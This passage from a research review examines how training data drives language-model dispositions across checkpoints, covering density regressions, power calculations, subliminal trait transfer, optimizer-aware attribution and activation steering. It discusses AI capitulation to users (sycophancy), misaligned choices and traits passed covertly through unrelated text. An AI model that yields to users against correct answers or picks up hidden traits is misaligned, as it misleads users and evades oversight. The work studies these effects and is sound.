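The share of each kind of text stays roughly constant within a shuffled stage, so a jump in a trait score there doesn't coincide with any obvious change in the data. The developers did change the data between stages. OLMo-3's jump in capitulation came within the first 4% of mid-training, which is good evidence that something about the new stage caused it. Huang and Cai say they can locate such jumps but can't isolate the cause, because several aspects of training change together.

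The jump doesn't identify a document because the window covers 2,000 batches, which would contain about two million sequences if the batches were the size of Pythia's. It doesn't identify a topic either, because instruction data covers many subjects and also introduces a new format, in which one speaker makes requests and another responds.

Some evidence suggests that the format mattered. Huang and Cai also measured deference in a single message, where the user tells the story and gives an opinion before the assistant replies. This score stayed at 0.33 to 0.34 across the boundary. If the new data had made the model generally more inclined to agree with users, the single-message score should have risen too. The model may instead have learned how a second turn relates to the first, which it could learn from dialogues that contain no flattery. It could equally have learned to give way from dialogues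 in which the assistant does so. The checkpoint scores are consistent with both explanations.

The jump also appears only when the test labels the speakers as User and Assistant, because the early checkpoints fail the comprehension check in OLMo-3's own chat format. Part of the rise may therefore come from better comprehension of the test.

Mid-training data is usually more carefully selected, and better data could improve the model's comprehension of the story and the user's opinion even if none of it is relevant to sycophancy. The learning rate also often changes when mid-training starts. The unexplained fall in misaligned choices that Tice and colleagues reported came at the start of mid-training too, when the share of misalignment documents had not changed.

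The test itself may change between pretraining and SFT. Yang and colleagues gave base models plain text to complete but used the chat format for later checkpoints, so some of the change in scores could come from the prompts. Yao and colleagues checked for this by running all their models in both formats. Some details changed, but the main behaviours appeared in both, so prompt format is unlikely to explain everything.

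An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by resuming training several times from the last checkpoint before the boundary. For OLMo-3, each run would need only about 2,000 steps.

| Data and settings after the boundary | What a similar jump in capitulation would suggest |
|---|---|
| Old data, new learning-rate schedule | The new data isn't necessary |
| New data without the instruction examples | Other new text or the new settings are enough |
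| Instruction examples rewritten as ordinary prose | The dialogue format isn't necessary |
| Dialogues in which the assistant keeps correct answers under pressure | Examples of an assistant giving way aren't necessary |

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind for a different trait, refusal of harmful requests. The researchers trained six branches from one OLMo-2 1B checkpoint, each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, then gave all six the same SFT and preference optimisation. One branch used safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of them. Another used ordinary web text.

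After SFT, these two branches refused harmful requests at about the same rate. During preference optimisation, the refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the web branch but only 24 in the safety branch. When two branches trained on the same safety and web text in opposite orders, the protection appeared only when the safety text came last. The effect nearly disappeared when the extra text was a much smaller fraction of the preceding training, so it may be weak at the end of a full-length run.

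Even this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of topic, because the safety text also differed from the web text in format and the branch went through its smaller corpus more than twice. But it shows that the date of a visible change can be misleading. Someone with only the checkpoint scores would date the difference between the two branches to preference optimisation, even though both had trained on identical data since the start of SFT.

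## Classifying documents and counting them per training window

If the order of the training data is public, a researcher can count the relevant text in each training window and compare the counts with changes in a trait score. The aim is to find out whether a category of text has an effect soon after the model trains on it, without identifying any single document. Nobody seems to have carried out the full procedure for a disposition, but several studies have tried parts of it.

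### From labels to a regression

The researcher first chooses a category, such as text about AI, and uses a keyword list or a classifier to decide which sequences belong to it. The content density of window k is then

d_k = sequences in the category / all sequences in window k

The next step is to relate density to changes in the trait score. If S_k is the score of the checkpoint at the end of window k, a simple regression is

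S_k − S_{k−1} = a + b₀ d_k + b₁ d_{k−1} + b₂ d_{k−2} + … + c x_k + error

Here b₀ is the effect of text in the latest window, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the delayed effects of text in earlier windows. The term x_k stands for other things that change during the run, such as the learning rate and the model's general prediction error.

The lagged terms show how long an effect lasts. If the score depended only on the latest window, each gain would disappear one window later, so b₁ would equal −b₀. If gains were permanent, b₁ would be zero.

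Two series that both drift over a training run will often correlate even if they are unrelated. To check for this, the researcher can shuffle the densities across windows several thousand times, rerun the regression each time, and count how often a shuffled series gives a coefficient as large as the real one. If the density drifts, shifting the whole series by a random number of windows is a stricter test because it preserves the drift.

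The researcher can also add the density of window k + 1 to the regression. The model hadn't trained on that text yet when it received the score S_k, so any apparent effect must come from something else, such as a shared trend. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for comparisons between models, a null test on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

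### Domain labels in Pythia's training windows

The closest working example comes from Nishida and colleagues, who labelled training text by domain and studied how its effect changed over the training run. Their 18 model configurations were six Pythia models of different sizes and twelve models from PolyPythia, a set of Pythia reruns with different random seeds. For each training window, they sampled sequences from the data the model had trained on, and a classifier assigned each sequence to one of 26 domains, such as Finance or Food and Drink.

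Their outcome was the distance between the model's current weights and its final weights. The contribution of a batch is the amount by which its update reduces the squared distance:

contribution = ‖θ_final − θ_t‖² − ‖θ_final − θ_{t+1}‖²

A negative contribution means the update moved the weights away from their final values. To divide a batch's contribution among its sequences, Nishida and colleagues assumed plain stochastic gradient descent, although Pythia's developers used an adaptive optimiser. Nishida and colleagues also treated all the sequences in a window as if the model had processed them at the checkpoint at the start of the window.

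They tested this second shortcut by retraining three windows of the 70-million-parameter model and saving every step. The rank correlation between approximate and exact contributions rose from 0.59 for the window starting at step 1,000 to 0.81 at step 10,000 and 0.95 at step 100,000. The shortcut is therefore least reliable early in training, when the weights change most between checkpoints.

The domain analysis used 100 sequences from each domain in each window and compared the highest and lowest 5% by contribution. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, science and computing text made up much of the lowest group during the first half of training. Later, text about books and literature became more common in the lowest group, while the share of science and technology in the highest group tended to rise. The same shift in high contributions from literature to technical subjects appeared in most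 other configurations.

This is weak evidence about dispositions, because an update can bring the weights closer to their final values without making the model more or less toxic. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that distance between weights doesn't directly measure changes in behaviour. They also tried a more specific target, the model's prediction error on held-out text from one domain. With that target, the ranking depended heavily on the domain they chose, and the shift from literature to technical text did not appear consistently. A toxicity or sycophancy score could easily produce yet another pattern.

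The analysis also leaves out density. It takes 100 sequences from every domain, which shows how much a typical sequence of each kind contributed, regardless of how many the window contained. A density regression instead counts the sequences and estimates one average effect for all of them.

The domains are also too broad for this purpose. Nishida and colleagues' examples of low-contribution text include web-page code under Computers and Electronics and a passage of formal logic under Science. Text about AI, except science fiction, would probably fall into the same two domains, and flattery could appear in any of the 26.

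### Measuring similarity instead of assigning labels

A researcher could avoid fixed categories by measuring how much training text lies close to the test prompts. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, developed a method of this kind. They drop the usual assumption of attribution research that a small set of examples is responsible for a behaviour. Instead, they use an embedding model to turn every piece of training text into a vector, and calculate the density of the training data around a query q:

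density(q) = (1/n) Σ K(x, q)

The sum runs over all n pieces of training text x. K is large when x and q are close together and near zero when they are far apart, so a thousand loosely related texts can add as much to the sum as one near-copy of q.

They first tested the method on planted text by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on exam-style questions mixed with paraphrases or exact copies of 1,000 test questions. The density around the leaked questions rose, and so did the model's accuracy on them. Across questions, higher density reliably predicted higher accuracy.

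The results for ordinary pretraining data were less clear. Kirchenbauer and colleagues divided the deduplicated Pile into about 3.5 billion short segments and tested the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on 10,000 of them. The model predicted a segment slightly better when the segment's 1,000 nearest neighbours were close. But when they calculated density from a random sample of the corpus instead, the relationship weakly reversed. They suggest that a text close to a random collection of other texts may not be close to anything in particular.

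At this scale, the result depends heavily on how near and distant text are combined. A thousand neighbours are such a small fraction of 3.5 billion segments that the random part far outweighs them in a properly weighted average. For a diffuse disposition, it isn't obvious which part to trust, because the relevant text might be neither very close to the test prompts nor randomly related to them.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues pooled the whole corpus, but the same calculation would work for each training window separately. The main problem would be choosing the prompts. Text close to a question about shutting down an AI includes stories in which the AI agrees to be shut down. Text close to a sycophancy test about a medical question may simply be about medicine. The method related each text's density to how well the model handled that text. A trait score describes behaviour across many prompts,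 so it is less likely to be related to density as directly.

### Topic and stance

We can't tell from a document's topic which way it might push a disposition. Tice and colleagues' aligned and misaligned synthetic documents had opposite effects, but a topic classifier would give both sets the same label. In a natural corpus, a window with more text about AI than usual might contain more of both kinds, and their effects would partly cancel.

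The density therefore needs a sign:

signed density = (sequences that favour the trait − sequences that oppose it) / all sequences

Determining whether a document encourages or discourages a disposition is harder than recognising its topic. Tice and colleagues note that their documents about well-behaved AI often describe a system that considers a misaligned action before rejecting it. A keyword list would find deception and power-seeking in such a document, and a sentiment classifier might label it hostile to AI. An article that condemns a racist remark may also quote it in full. To recognise sycophancy, a classifier has to determine whether the person who gave way had been right.

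Broad labels also include a lot of text that may have no effect. The broad blocklist Tice and colleagues used is sensible for a filtering experiment, because removing some harmless text does little damage. In a regression, the harmless text adds random variation to the count and makes the effect of the rest harder to detect.

### Traits transmitted through unrelated text

Even a perfect stance classifier can only identify relevant documents if their text visibly relates to the trait. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from text that has no visible connection with it. In an experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model that preferred a particular animal generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any explicit reference to the animal. A "student" model trained on the numbers still came to prefer that animal.

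The theoretical explanation assumes that the teacher and student started from the same weights. Training the teacher to prefer an animal moves its weights in some direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. When the student learns to reproduce those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction, and it picks up the preference as a side effect.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied this effect in base models, mainly the 160-million-parameter Pythia. They fine-tuned a teacher on sentences such as "My favorite animal is the [chosen animal]". They then had the teacher continue lists of random numbers and trained a student on 10,000 of the continuations. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference.

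When teacher and student came from the same base model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different initial weights and had trained on data in a different order, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is usually much weaker.

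Part of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues measured how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences, then replaced all the numbers in an unbiased model's sequences with random draws at those frequencies. These artificial sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in three Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters. No topic or stance label would distinguish such sequences from harmless ones.

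The effect also changed during pretraining. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers and students from 15 checkpoints between steps 25,000 and 143,000. Transfer was weak at the earlier checkpoints and then increased sharply, at a step that differed between models. They also paired teachers from one checkpoint with students from another. Numbers from a teacher based on the step-85,000 checkpoint had a larger effect on students from later checkpoints than on students from the same checkpoint. The same text can therefore have little effect in one window and a large effect in another, but the regression above assumes a constant b₀. Wang and colleagues' finding that influence on prediction error varies over a run also suggests that this assumption is wrong.

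Probably little of this happens in an ordinary Pythia run. The Pile dates from 2020 and contains little text by other language models. The students in these experiments trained only on the teacher's numbers, often for many passes, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to come with worse general predictions. The traits were simple preferences for animals, colours and trees. But recent mid-training and fine-tuning data include a lot of text by other models. For those stages, a researcher should record which model wrote each document as well as its topic.

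Tang and colleagues also found errors in the documentation of the PolyPythia models. Three of them were supposed to differ from the original 160-million-parameter model only in their initial weights, but started training from the same weights. Three others did not follow their documented data orders. Tang and colleagues discovered this from the internal vectors for rare tokens, which barely change until the model trains on text containing those tokens.

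Nishida and colleagues had used both groups to check whether their results held across seeds, so the close agreement between runs with supposedly different initial weights is weaker evidence than it appeared. The wrong data orders are a broader problem, because anyone who relies on them would count text from the wrong windows. The same check found no mismatch with the published data for the original Pythia model.

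### The size of random variation

If the labels are perfect and the data order is correct, random shuffling helps considerably because it keeps density unrelated to the learning rate and the stage of training. If density then predicted changes in the trait score, that would be fairly good evidence that the text caused them. But shuffling also makes all the windows nearly identical.

A 1,000-step Pythia window contains N = 1,024,000 sequences. If a share p of all sequences belongs to the category and shuffling places each one independently, the number in a window has

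mean = Np, standard deviation = √(Np(1 − p))

For p = 9.3%, the share that Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged, the mean number of flagged documents per window is about 95,200 and the standard deviation is about 294, or 0.31% of the mean. The share of flagged documents in a typical window would therefore be between 9.27% and 9.33%.

To translate this into a trait score, we can borrow the 14-point gap (45% against 31%) between Tice and colleagues' unfiltered and filtered models. Suppose that this whole difference depended on the latest window alone. This is far more favourable to the method than anything we should expect. Random variation in density would then move the score by

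14 × 0.0031 ≈ 0.04 percentage points

The sampling error of a 45% score on 2,671 questions is much larger:

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 2,671) ≈ 0.96 percentage points

The regression uses changes between checkpoints, which multiplies both numbers by √2 and leaves their ratio r at about 0.045. The number of windows needed to detect a relationship this weak is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / r² ≈ 3,900

The two constants correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Pythia has only 143 windows of this length, so the chance of detecting the effect would be about 8%, compared with a 5% chance of a false positive if there were no effect.

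The researcher would also have to label every sequence rather than a sample. Nishida and colleagues used 1,000 sequences for some of their analyses, but a density estimated from a sample of that size would have an error of about 0.9 percentage points. The true density varies by only 0.03 points from window to window, so most of the variation between estimates would be due to chance.

This calculation uses the density, the 14-point gap and the questions from Tice and colleagues' models, whose training data differed from Pythia's. It also assumes that the score changes in proportion to the density and that the errors are independent, but the errors are correlated because successive changes share a checkpoint.

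Sequences might not be independent either. If shuffling kept related sequences together in groups of four, the density would vary twice as much, and about 1,000 windows would be enough. But questions based on the same article probably have related answers, which would make the sampling error larger than 0.96 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for this. Asking each question in eight formats, as Tice and colleagues did, doesn't provide eight independent questions. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions rather than paraphrases.

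### Paired questions and gradual accumulation

The calculation above treats the scores of two checkpoints as if they came from separate sets of questions. If both checkpoints answer the same ones, the researcher can subtract the answers question by question. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard error for this paired comparison as the standard deviation of the differences divided by √N, where N is now the number of questions. When two checkpoints have the same sampling error SE, and ρ is the correlation between their answers, this is equivalent to

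SE(paired) = SE × √(2(1 − ρ))

Pairing makes no difference if the answers are unrelated, and it eliminates the error if they agree perfectly, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also points out. The number of windows needed falls to about 3,900 × (1 − ρ), so a correlation of ρ = 0.9 would reduce it to about 390.

The correlation would have to be at least 0.96 to get down to Pythia's 143 windows, which means neighbouring checkpoints could differ on no more than about 50 of the 2,671 questions. That may be unrealistic, given how much the patterns of yielding that Huang and Cai reported changed between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints. Using the probability of each answer instead of counting choices might help, because a small shift in probability can change the choice when the model is nearly undecided.

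Pairing and additional questions reduce only measurement error. The other 90% of the text also changes the model between checkpoints, and some of those changes will affect the trait score. No set of questions can remove this variation, and the calculation leaves it out.

Better labels would also reduce the number of windows needed. Suppose that a quarter of the flagged text, about 2.3% of the data, caused the whole 14-point gap and the rest had no effect. The amount of rarer text varies more between windows relative to its average, so a researcher who could identify exactly that quarter would need about 900 windows instead of 3,900. If the correlation between answers were also 0.9, the researcher would need about 90, which is fewer than Pythia has.

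However, all these figures assume that the score depends on the latest window. The evidence suggests that diffuse dispositions build up over a much longer period. If the score depended equally on the last ten windows, each window would have a tenth of the effect, and the number needed would increase a hundredfold.

| Text responsible for the gap | Correlation between answers | Windows needed if only the latest counts | Windows needed if the last ten count equally |
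|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged text | 0 | 3,900 | 390,000 |
| All flagged text | 0.9 | 390 | 39,000 |
| An identifiable quarter of it | 0 | 900 | 90,000 |
| An identifiable quarter of it | 0.9 | 90 | 9,000 |

Longer windows wouldn't solve the problem. Combining ten windows into one would match the period over which the score responds, but the density would then vary by only about 0.1% of its mean, and only 14 windows would be left to compare.

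A null result from such a regression would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the text matters. In a shuffled run, the density hardly varies enough to produce a strong positive result, so such a result would more likely come from an error in the data order or a shared trend.

### Runs with uneven data

The method is more practical when the density varies for some other reason. Under the same generous assumptions, 143 windows would be enough if the density varied by about 1.6% of its mean, for example between 9.15% and 9.45%. If the last ten windows counted equally, the density would have to vary by about 16% of its mean.

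Reordering the data can produce much larger differences. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on the same sequences from the Pile in several orders. One order was random. The others sorted the sequences by the age at which people typically learn the words in them, how common those words are, or how varied their verbs are.

Sorting the text by these linguistic measures also sorted it by source. When text with the rarest words came first, the model trained on much of the GitHub code and StackExchange questions early in the run. Medical abstracts were most common around the middle, and general web pages towards the end. In the randomly ordered run, the mix of sources stayed nearly constant.

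The amount of text about AI or of toxic comments would vary a lot during such a run, but the causes would be hard to separate. A window with more web pages has more arguments between strangers, but it also has less code, different vocabulary and a different level of difficulty. Elgaar and Amiri make the same point about their own results, which they interpret as effects of ordering and not of linguistic difficulty alone. A classifier may also make more mistakes on some sources than on others, so part of the apparent change in density could come from a change in its error rate.

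Document density is particularly uninformative when it changes smoothly over the run. If it rises steadily, it follows the same course as everything else the model learns, so 143 windows provide little more information than one comparison between early and late training. The test with future windows doesn't help much either, because each window closely resembles the next.

Training on the same data in reverse order would separate some of these effects. If a trait score followed the density in both runs, general progress in training couldn't explain it. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed an ordering by verb variety, it lost much of its accuracy advantage. They tested grammar and reasoning rather than dispositions, but found that order alone can matter. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on one type of grammatical question by about 14 points compared with random order, averaged over models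 from 14 to 410 million parameters.

Mid-training offers natural variation without a special experiment. In Tice and colleagues' data, the flagged share fell by 15% at the start of mid-training, from 9.30% to 7.88%. That drop is about fifty times the random variation between Pythia windows. If the score followed the latest window, it would fall by around 2 points. But much else changed at the same time, and one boundary provides only one comparison. Researchers could collect such boundaries from many models, although developers tend to make similar changes together.

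Planted bursts avoid most of these problems. An experimenter could choose half of the windows at random and move relevant text into them from the other half, so that the chosen windows had 50% more than average and the others 50% less. Random selection would also make the shuffling test a proper significance test, because any other half of the windows would have been equally likely to be chosen.

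Even if the score depended equally on the last ten windows, each window's deviation would then change the score by about 0.7 points. Detecting this without paired questions would take around 30 windows, plus a few more for the lagged terms. Thirty Pythia windows contain about 63 billion tokens, a fifth of the full run. The result would still apply to the category as a whole, including other subjects that tend to appear in the same documents.

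In an existing shuffled run, the density varies much more between single batches than between windows. At a density of 1%, a Pythia batch contains about 10 relevant sequences, give or take 3, so one batch may easily have twice as many as another. A window of 1,000 batches at the same density contains 10,240, give or take about 100, so counting per window removes nearly all of the variation in density that the regression depends on.

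## Measuring behaviour batch by batch

To use the variation in density between batches, a researcher has to measure how a single weight update changes the trait score. Ideally, the researcher would restore the model to its state just before a recorded batch, score it, train it on that batch and score it again.

### Restoring the model and the batch

Restoring the model requires more than its weights. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), an OLMo training checkpoint contains the weights, two running averages that the optimiser keeps for every weight, the position in the data, and the state of the random-number generator. The weights and averages take up 12 bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint of a 166.7-billion-parameter model occupies 1,863 GiB. In the same format, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model would need about 83 GB per checkpoint.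 Saving one at each of its 143,000 steps would take about 12 petabytes, which is why developers save so few.

The batch is easier to recover, at least for Pythia, because Biderman and colleagues released tools that rebuild the original data loaders.

### A first-order estimate

A researcher can also estimate the effect of a batch without applying it. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, an update moves the weights by −η times the gradient of the batch loss, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the trait score S changes by roughly the dot product of that movement with the gradient of S:

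change in S ≈ −η ∇S(θ) · ∇L_batch(θ)

The batch loss is an average over B sequences, so the estimate splits into a sum:

change in S ≈ −(η/B) Σ ∇S(θ) · ∇ℓ(θ, z)

Each term estimates the contribution of one sequence z. It is positive if the weight changes that reduce the loss on z also raise the trait score. The term differs from Wang and colleagues' trajectory-specific influence only in its sign, in using the trait score instead of the test loss, and in leaving out all later training.

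*OptiSelect* (2026) traces the idea to TracIn, a 2020 data attribution method that adds up gradient dot products over saved checkpoints without accounting for the optimiser's rescaling of the gradients. A later method, LESS, accounts for part of that rescaling.

### What Adam carries over from earlier batches

Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. Most use Adam or its variant AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight. If g_t is the gradient of the current batch, then

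m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

change in S ≈ −η ∇S · m_t / (√v_t + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, earlier batches supply 90% of the weight in m_t, so a simple before-and-after comparison for the current batch mostly measures the effect of earlier ones.

The solution is to start two branches from the same restored state and give them different batches, A and B. Both branches inherit the same momentum, so it largely cancels:

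difference in S ≈ −η (1 − β₁) ∇S · (g_A − g_B) / (√v + ε)

The rest of each batch's update arrives over the following steps. If both branches then continue with identical batches, about 90% of the update will have arrived after 22 steps. Chang and colleagues saw the same delay in the probability of their invented facts, which peaked some steps after exposure.

The other average, v_t, makes it harder to divide the effect among documents. It contains the square of the batch gradient, so one document's contribution depends on the rest of the batch. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, treat the optimiser's state as fixed during each step, so that the effect is again approximately the sum of each document's contribution. They also trained the same network on many random subsets of its data, both with plain gradient descent and with Adam. The estimated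 values of individual examples under the two optimisers had a correlation of only 0.06.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem in language models. Wang and colleagues had checked their estimates against retraining only on small image classifiers. Deng and colleagues made the same check on GPT-2, which they trained further on Wikipedia text with AdamW. At a learning rate of 0.0001, an estimate that assumed plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the true effects of removing examples. An estimate that followed AdamW's actual updates had a rank correlation of 0.73.

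Estimates for a fine-tuned Llama model with a billion parameters were less accurate, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.67 even after this correction. In small image classifiers, the error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining. The formula should therefore be better at predicting the effect of a single batch than the behaviour of the finished model, although none of these experiments tested it on a trait score.

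### Batches that fall between checkpoints

Few recorded batches come directly after a released checkpoint. In Pythia, only the checkpoints at steps 0, 1 and 2 are a single batch apart, and trait scores that early in training aren't meaningful. A researcher can replay the batch that follows each later checkpoint, but that covers only about one batch in a thousand. SmolLM3's checkpoints are 40,000 steps apart, according to *Learning to Read Out* (2026).

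To test any other batch, the researcher has to resume training from the previous checkpoint and continue up to that batch. In Pythia this takes 500 steps on average, or about a billion tokens. In SmolLM3 it would take 20,000 steps, or about 47 billion tokens.

Open models also rarely include the optimiser's state, as *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) notes. In an experiment with a 405-million-parameter model, runs that kept the old state and runs that discarded it differed slightly at first but reached similar losses after 40 billion tokens. Those early differences matter little for a long run but would affect a one-batch test.

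A rerun may not reproduce the original model either. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an undated personal blog post, describes resuming Pythia models from step 0 in the original software environment and never getting identical weights. For the 70-million-parameter model, the cosine similarity between rerun and released weights was 0.9999 at step 128 and 0.93 at step 1,000. By then, a rerun on the wrong version of the Pile matched the released weights almost as well, at 0.92.

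In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the number of partial batches each processor added up before combining its total with the others made the most difference, probably because it changes how the sums are rounded. The author also found that some released checkpoint files were copies of one another, and that the deduplicated 2.8-billion-parameter model had probably trained on the standard Pile. If so, the documented data order would give the wrong batches for that model.

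A rerun can still provide a valid test because both branches start from the same rerun state. The test measures the batch's effect on a model very similar to the original, which is probably close enough unless the effect depends on fine details of the weights.

### Controls for a replay

Any batch will change the trait score a little, so the researcher needs to know how large a change is normal. Replaying a few hundred random batches from the same starting state gives a range for comparison. Replaying one batch several times shows how much of the variation comes from the hardware.

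Even an unusual change in behaviour after a batch doesn't identify the text responsible. A batch with many arguments about AI may also contain more forum posts, and either could have caused the change. The control sequences should therefore match the relevant ones in topic, source and length. The best design changes as little of the batch as possible.

For example, suppose the effects of individual sequences on the score have a standard deviation of σ, and relevant sequences raise it by 0.5σ more than others on average. If one batch contains 14 relevant sequences and another contains 7, the expected difference is 7 × 0.5σ = 3.5σ, but random variation among all 2,048 sequences has a standard deviation of √2,048 σ, or about 45σ. Detecting the difference would take about 1,300 such pairs of batches.

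If the researcher instead takes one batch and replaces 7 of its 14 relevant sequences with matched controls, the expected difference is the same. The random variation comes from only 14 sequences and falls to about 3.7σ, so 9 pairs would be enough. If the average effect were a tenth of σ instead of half, the researcher would need about 220 pairs.

Researchers also need to repeat the test from several checkpoints and in models with different random seeds, because the same text can have different effects at different stages of training. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) used a set-up close to a replay, but with thousands of altered batches. They resumed training Pythia from its 50,000-step checkpoint, with its optimiser state and original data stream, and also resumed training OLMo 2 models. For the first 5,000 of 10,000 steps, four of the 32 sequences in each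 batch were about invented entities and their properties.

The entities formed a hidden family tree, in which close relatives shared more properties. One further property appeared in training for only one entity. Sobotka and colleagues used fixed sentence templates to measure the log-probability of that property for the entity's closest relative, and compared it with that of properties the model had seen only with more distant entities. The new property transferred more strongly to the close relative. This advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text.

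This effect is closer to a disposition than recall of a stated fact is, because no training sentence gave the tested answer. It was stronger in models resumed from later checkpoints, and it faded once the invented text stopped appearing in training. Every experiment used three random seeds, each with newly invented words. But the same few facts appeared in every altered batch, so the signal was far more concentrated than any that would shape a diffuse disposition.

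### Fixed answers or judged text

A one-batch test needs a trait score that can register very small changes. One option is to write pairs of answers, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't, and average the difference in their log-probabilities:

S = average of [log p(trait answer) − log p(other answer)]

This score takes little compute. A thousand answer pairs, with 100 tokens for each prompt and answer combined, come to 200,000 tokens, less than a tenth of a Pythia batch. Scoring them takes about 3% of the compute for the batch's update, because it needs no gradients. The score also varies smoothly with the weights, so the first-order formula applies.

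The other option is to let the model write freely and have a judge rate the text. This is closer to what people mean by a disposition, but it costs more and adds sampling noise. Moskvoretskii and colleagues generated ten continuations of up to 64 tokens for each of 20 neutral prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini rate them from 0 to 100. Without steering, the final OLMo-3 base model's malice scores averaged 1.5, with a standard deviation of 8.7. The standard error for 200 continuations is therefore about 0.6, which is far too large to detect the effect of one ordinary batch.

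Capitulation in OLMo-3 rose by 0.35 over 2,000 steps, one of the largest changes Huang and Cai recorded, but the average rise per step was only 0.000175. If a judge labelled each continuation as yielding or not, and about half yielded, detecting a change of that size would take about 130 million continuations before the update and as many after it. Measuring the change on fixed answers avoids sampling noise, but the result may not extend to other prompts.

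Judge models also make errors. Human raters agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, about 91% of the time, but each comparison paired a continuation it had rated below 20 with one it had rated above 70. High agreement on such clear cases doesn't establish that the judge can distinguish a 40 from a 45.

Fixed answers have a different weakness in early models. A model that can't yet write a sentence still gives every answer a probability, which may only reflect how common the answer's words are. With judged text, the incoherence is easy to see. Even in a fluent model, the log-probabilities can shift between two answers that the model would almost never write. A sensible compromise is to use fixed answers for single batches and check at regular checkpoints that their scores rise and fall with those from judged text.

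### When activation directions become usable

A third kind of probe uses activation directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for directions for malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour in 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. The first usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. The malice direction had nearly its full steering effect by about then, while humour had barely become steerable by the end.

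In five checkpoints, steering with the real directions had three to ten times the effect of steering with random directions or with directions computed after shuffling the trait labels. This ruled out the possibility that any disturbance would make the text more malicious or flattering.

Directions from early checkpoints also steered the post-trained OLMo-3 Instruct model, although those from later checkpoints generally worked better. Supervised fine-tuning reduced only the effect for rudeness, while the effects for malice and sycophancy fell during preference optimisation. In Apertus, however, malice directions from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained model.

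The directions moved the most early in pretraining and gradually settled. The continuations used to compute them also changed. Cruelty for its own sake became more common in the malicious continuations. Evasive answers became rarer in the sycophantic continuations from OLMo-3, but not in those from Apertus.

A trait also has more than one usable direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues derived one direction for malice from the character descriptions, one from dialogues and one from short stories. The three had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet each made the model more malicious.

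These dates mark when a representation became usable. The model may not tend to act on it until much later, if ever. To predict a villain's next line, a model needs some representation of malice, even if it rarely produces malicious text otherwise. OLMo-3 had a usable malice direction from about 13 billion tokens, but after 6 trillion tokens its average malice score on neutral prompts was still 1.5 out of 100.

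A tendency depends on where the model's activations normally lie along the direction. A batch could shift that position on neutral prompts without changing the direction, or change the direction without affecting what the model usually writes. The 0.22% figure is also an upper limit on when the representation formed, because the method fails on checkpoints that can't yet write coherently.

### Using directions to rank training data

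Activation directions can also help researchers choose which text to test. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used these directions to trace a fault in OLMo 2 7B. After preference optimisation, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", which it had almost never done before that stage.

They took 150 prompts that produced the fault and paired a harmful response from the later model with a harmless one from the earlier model. They ran both through the earlier model and averaged the differences in activation to get a direction for the fault. For each of the 378,341 preference pairs, they computed a similar difference between the preferred and rejected responses:

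score = cosine similarity (direction for the fault, preferred − rejected)

Many of the highest-scoring pairs were labelling errors, in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri then removed the highest-scoring pairs, or swapped their labels, and repeated preference optimisation. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on 120 test prompts, which was 7.6% with the original data.

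| Change to the data | Random pairs | Gradient method | Activation direction | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Remove 12,000 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Remove 30,000 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Swap 3,000 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Swap 12,000 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Swap 30,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

The activation direction did best when 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, were removed, but did worse than the other two methods when only 3,000 were removed. It was also the cheapest, at about $30 to rank the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

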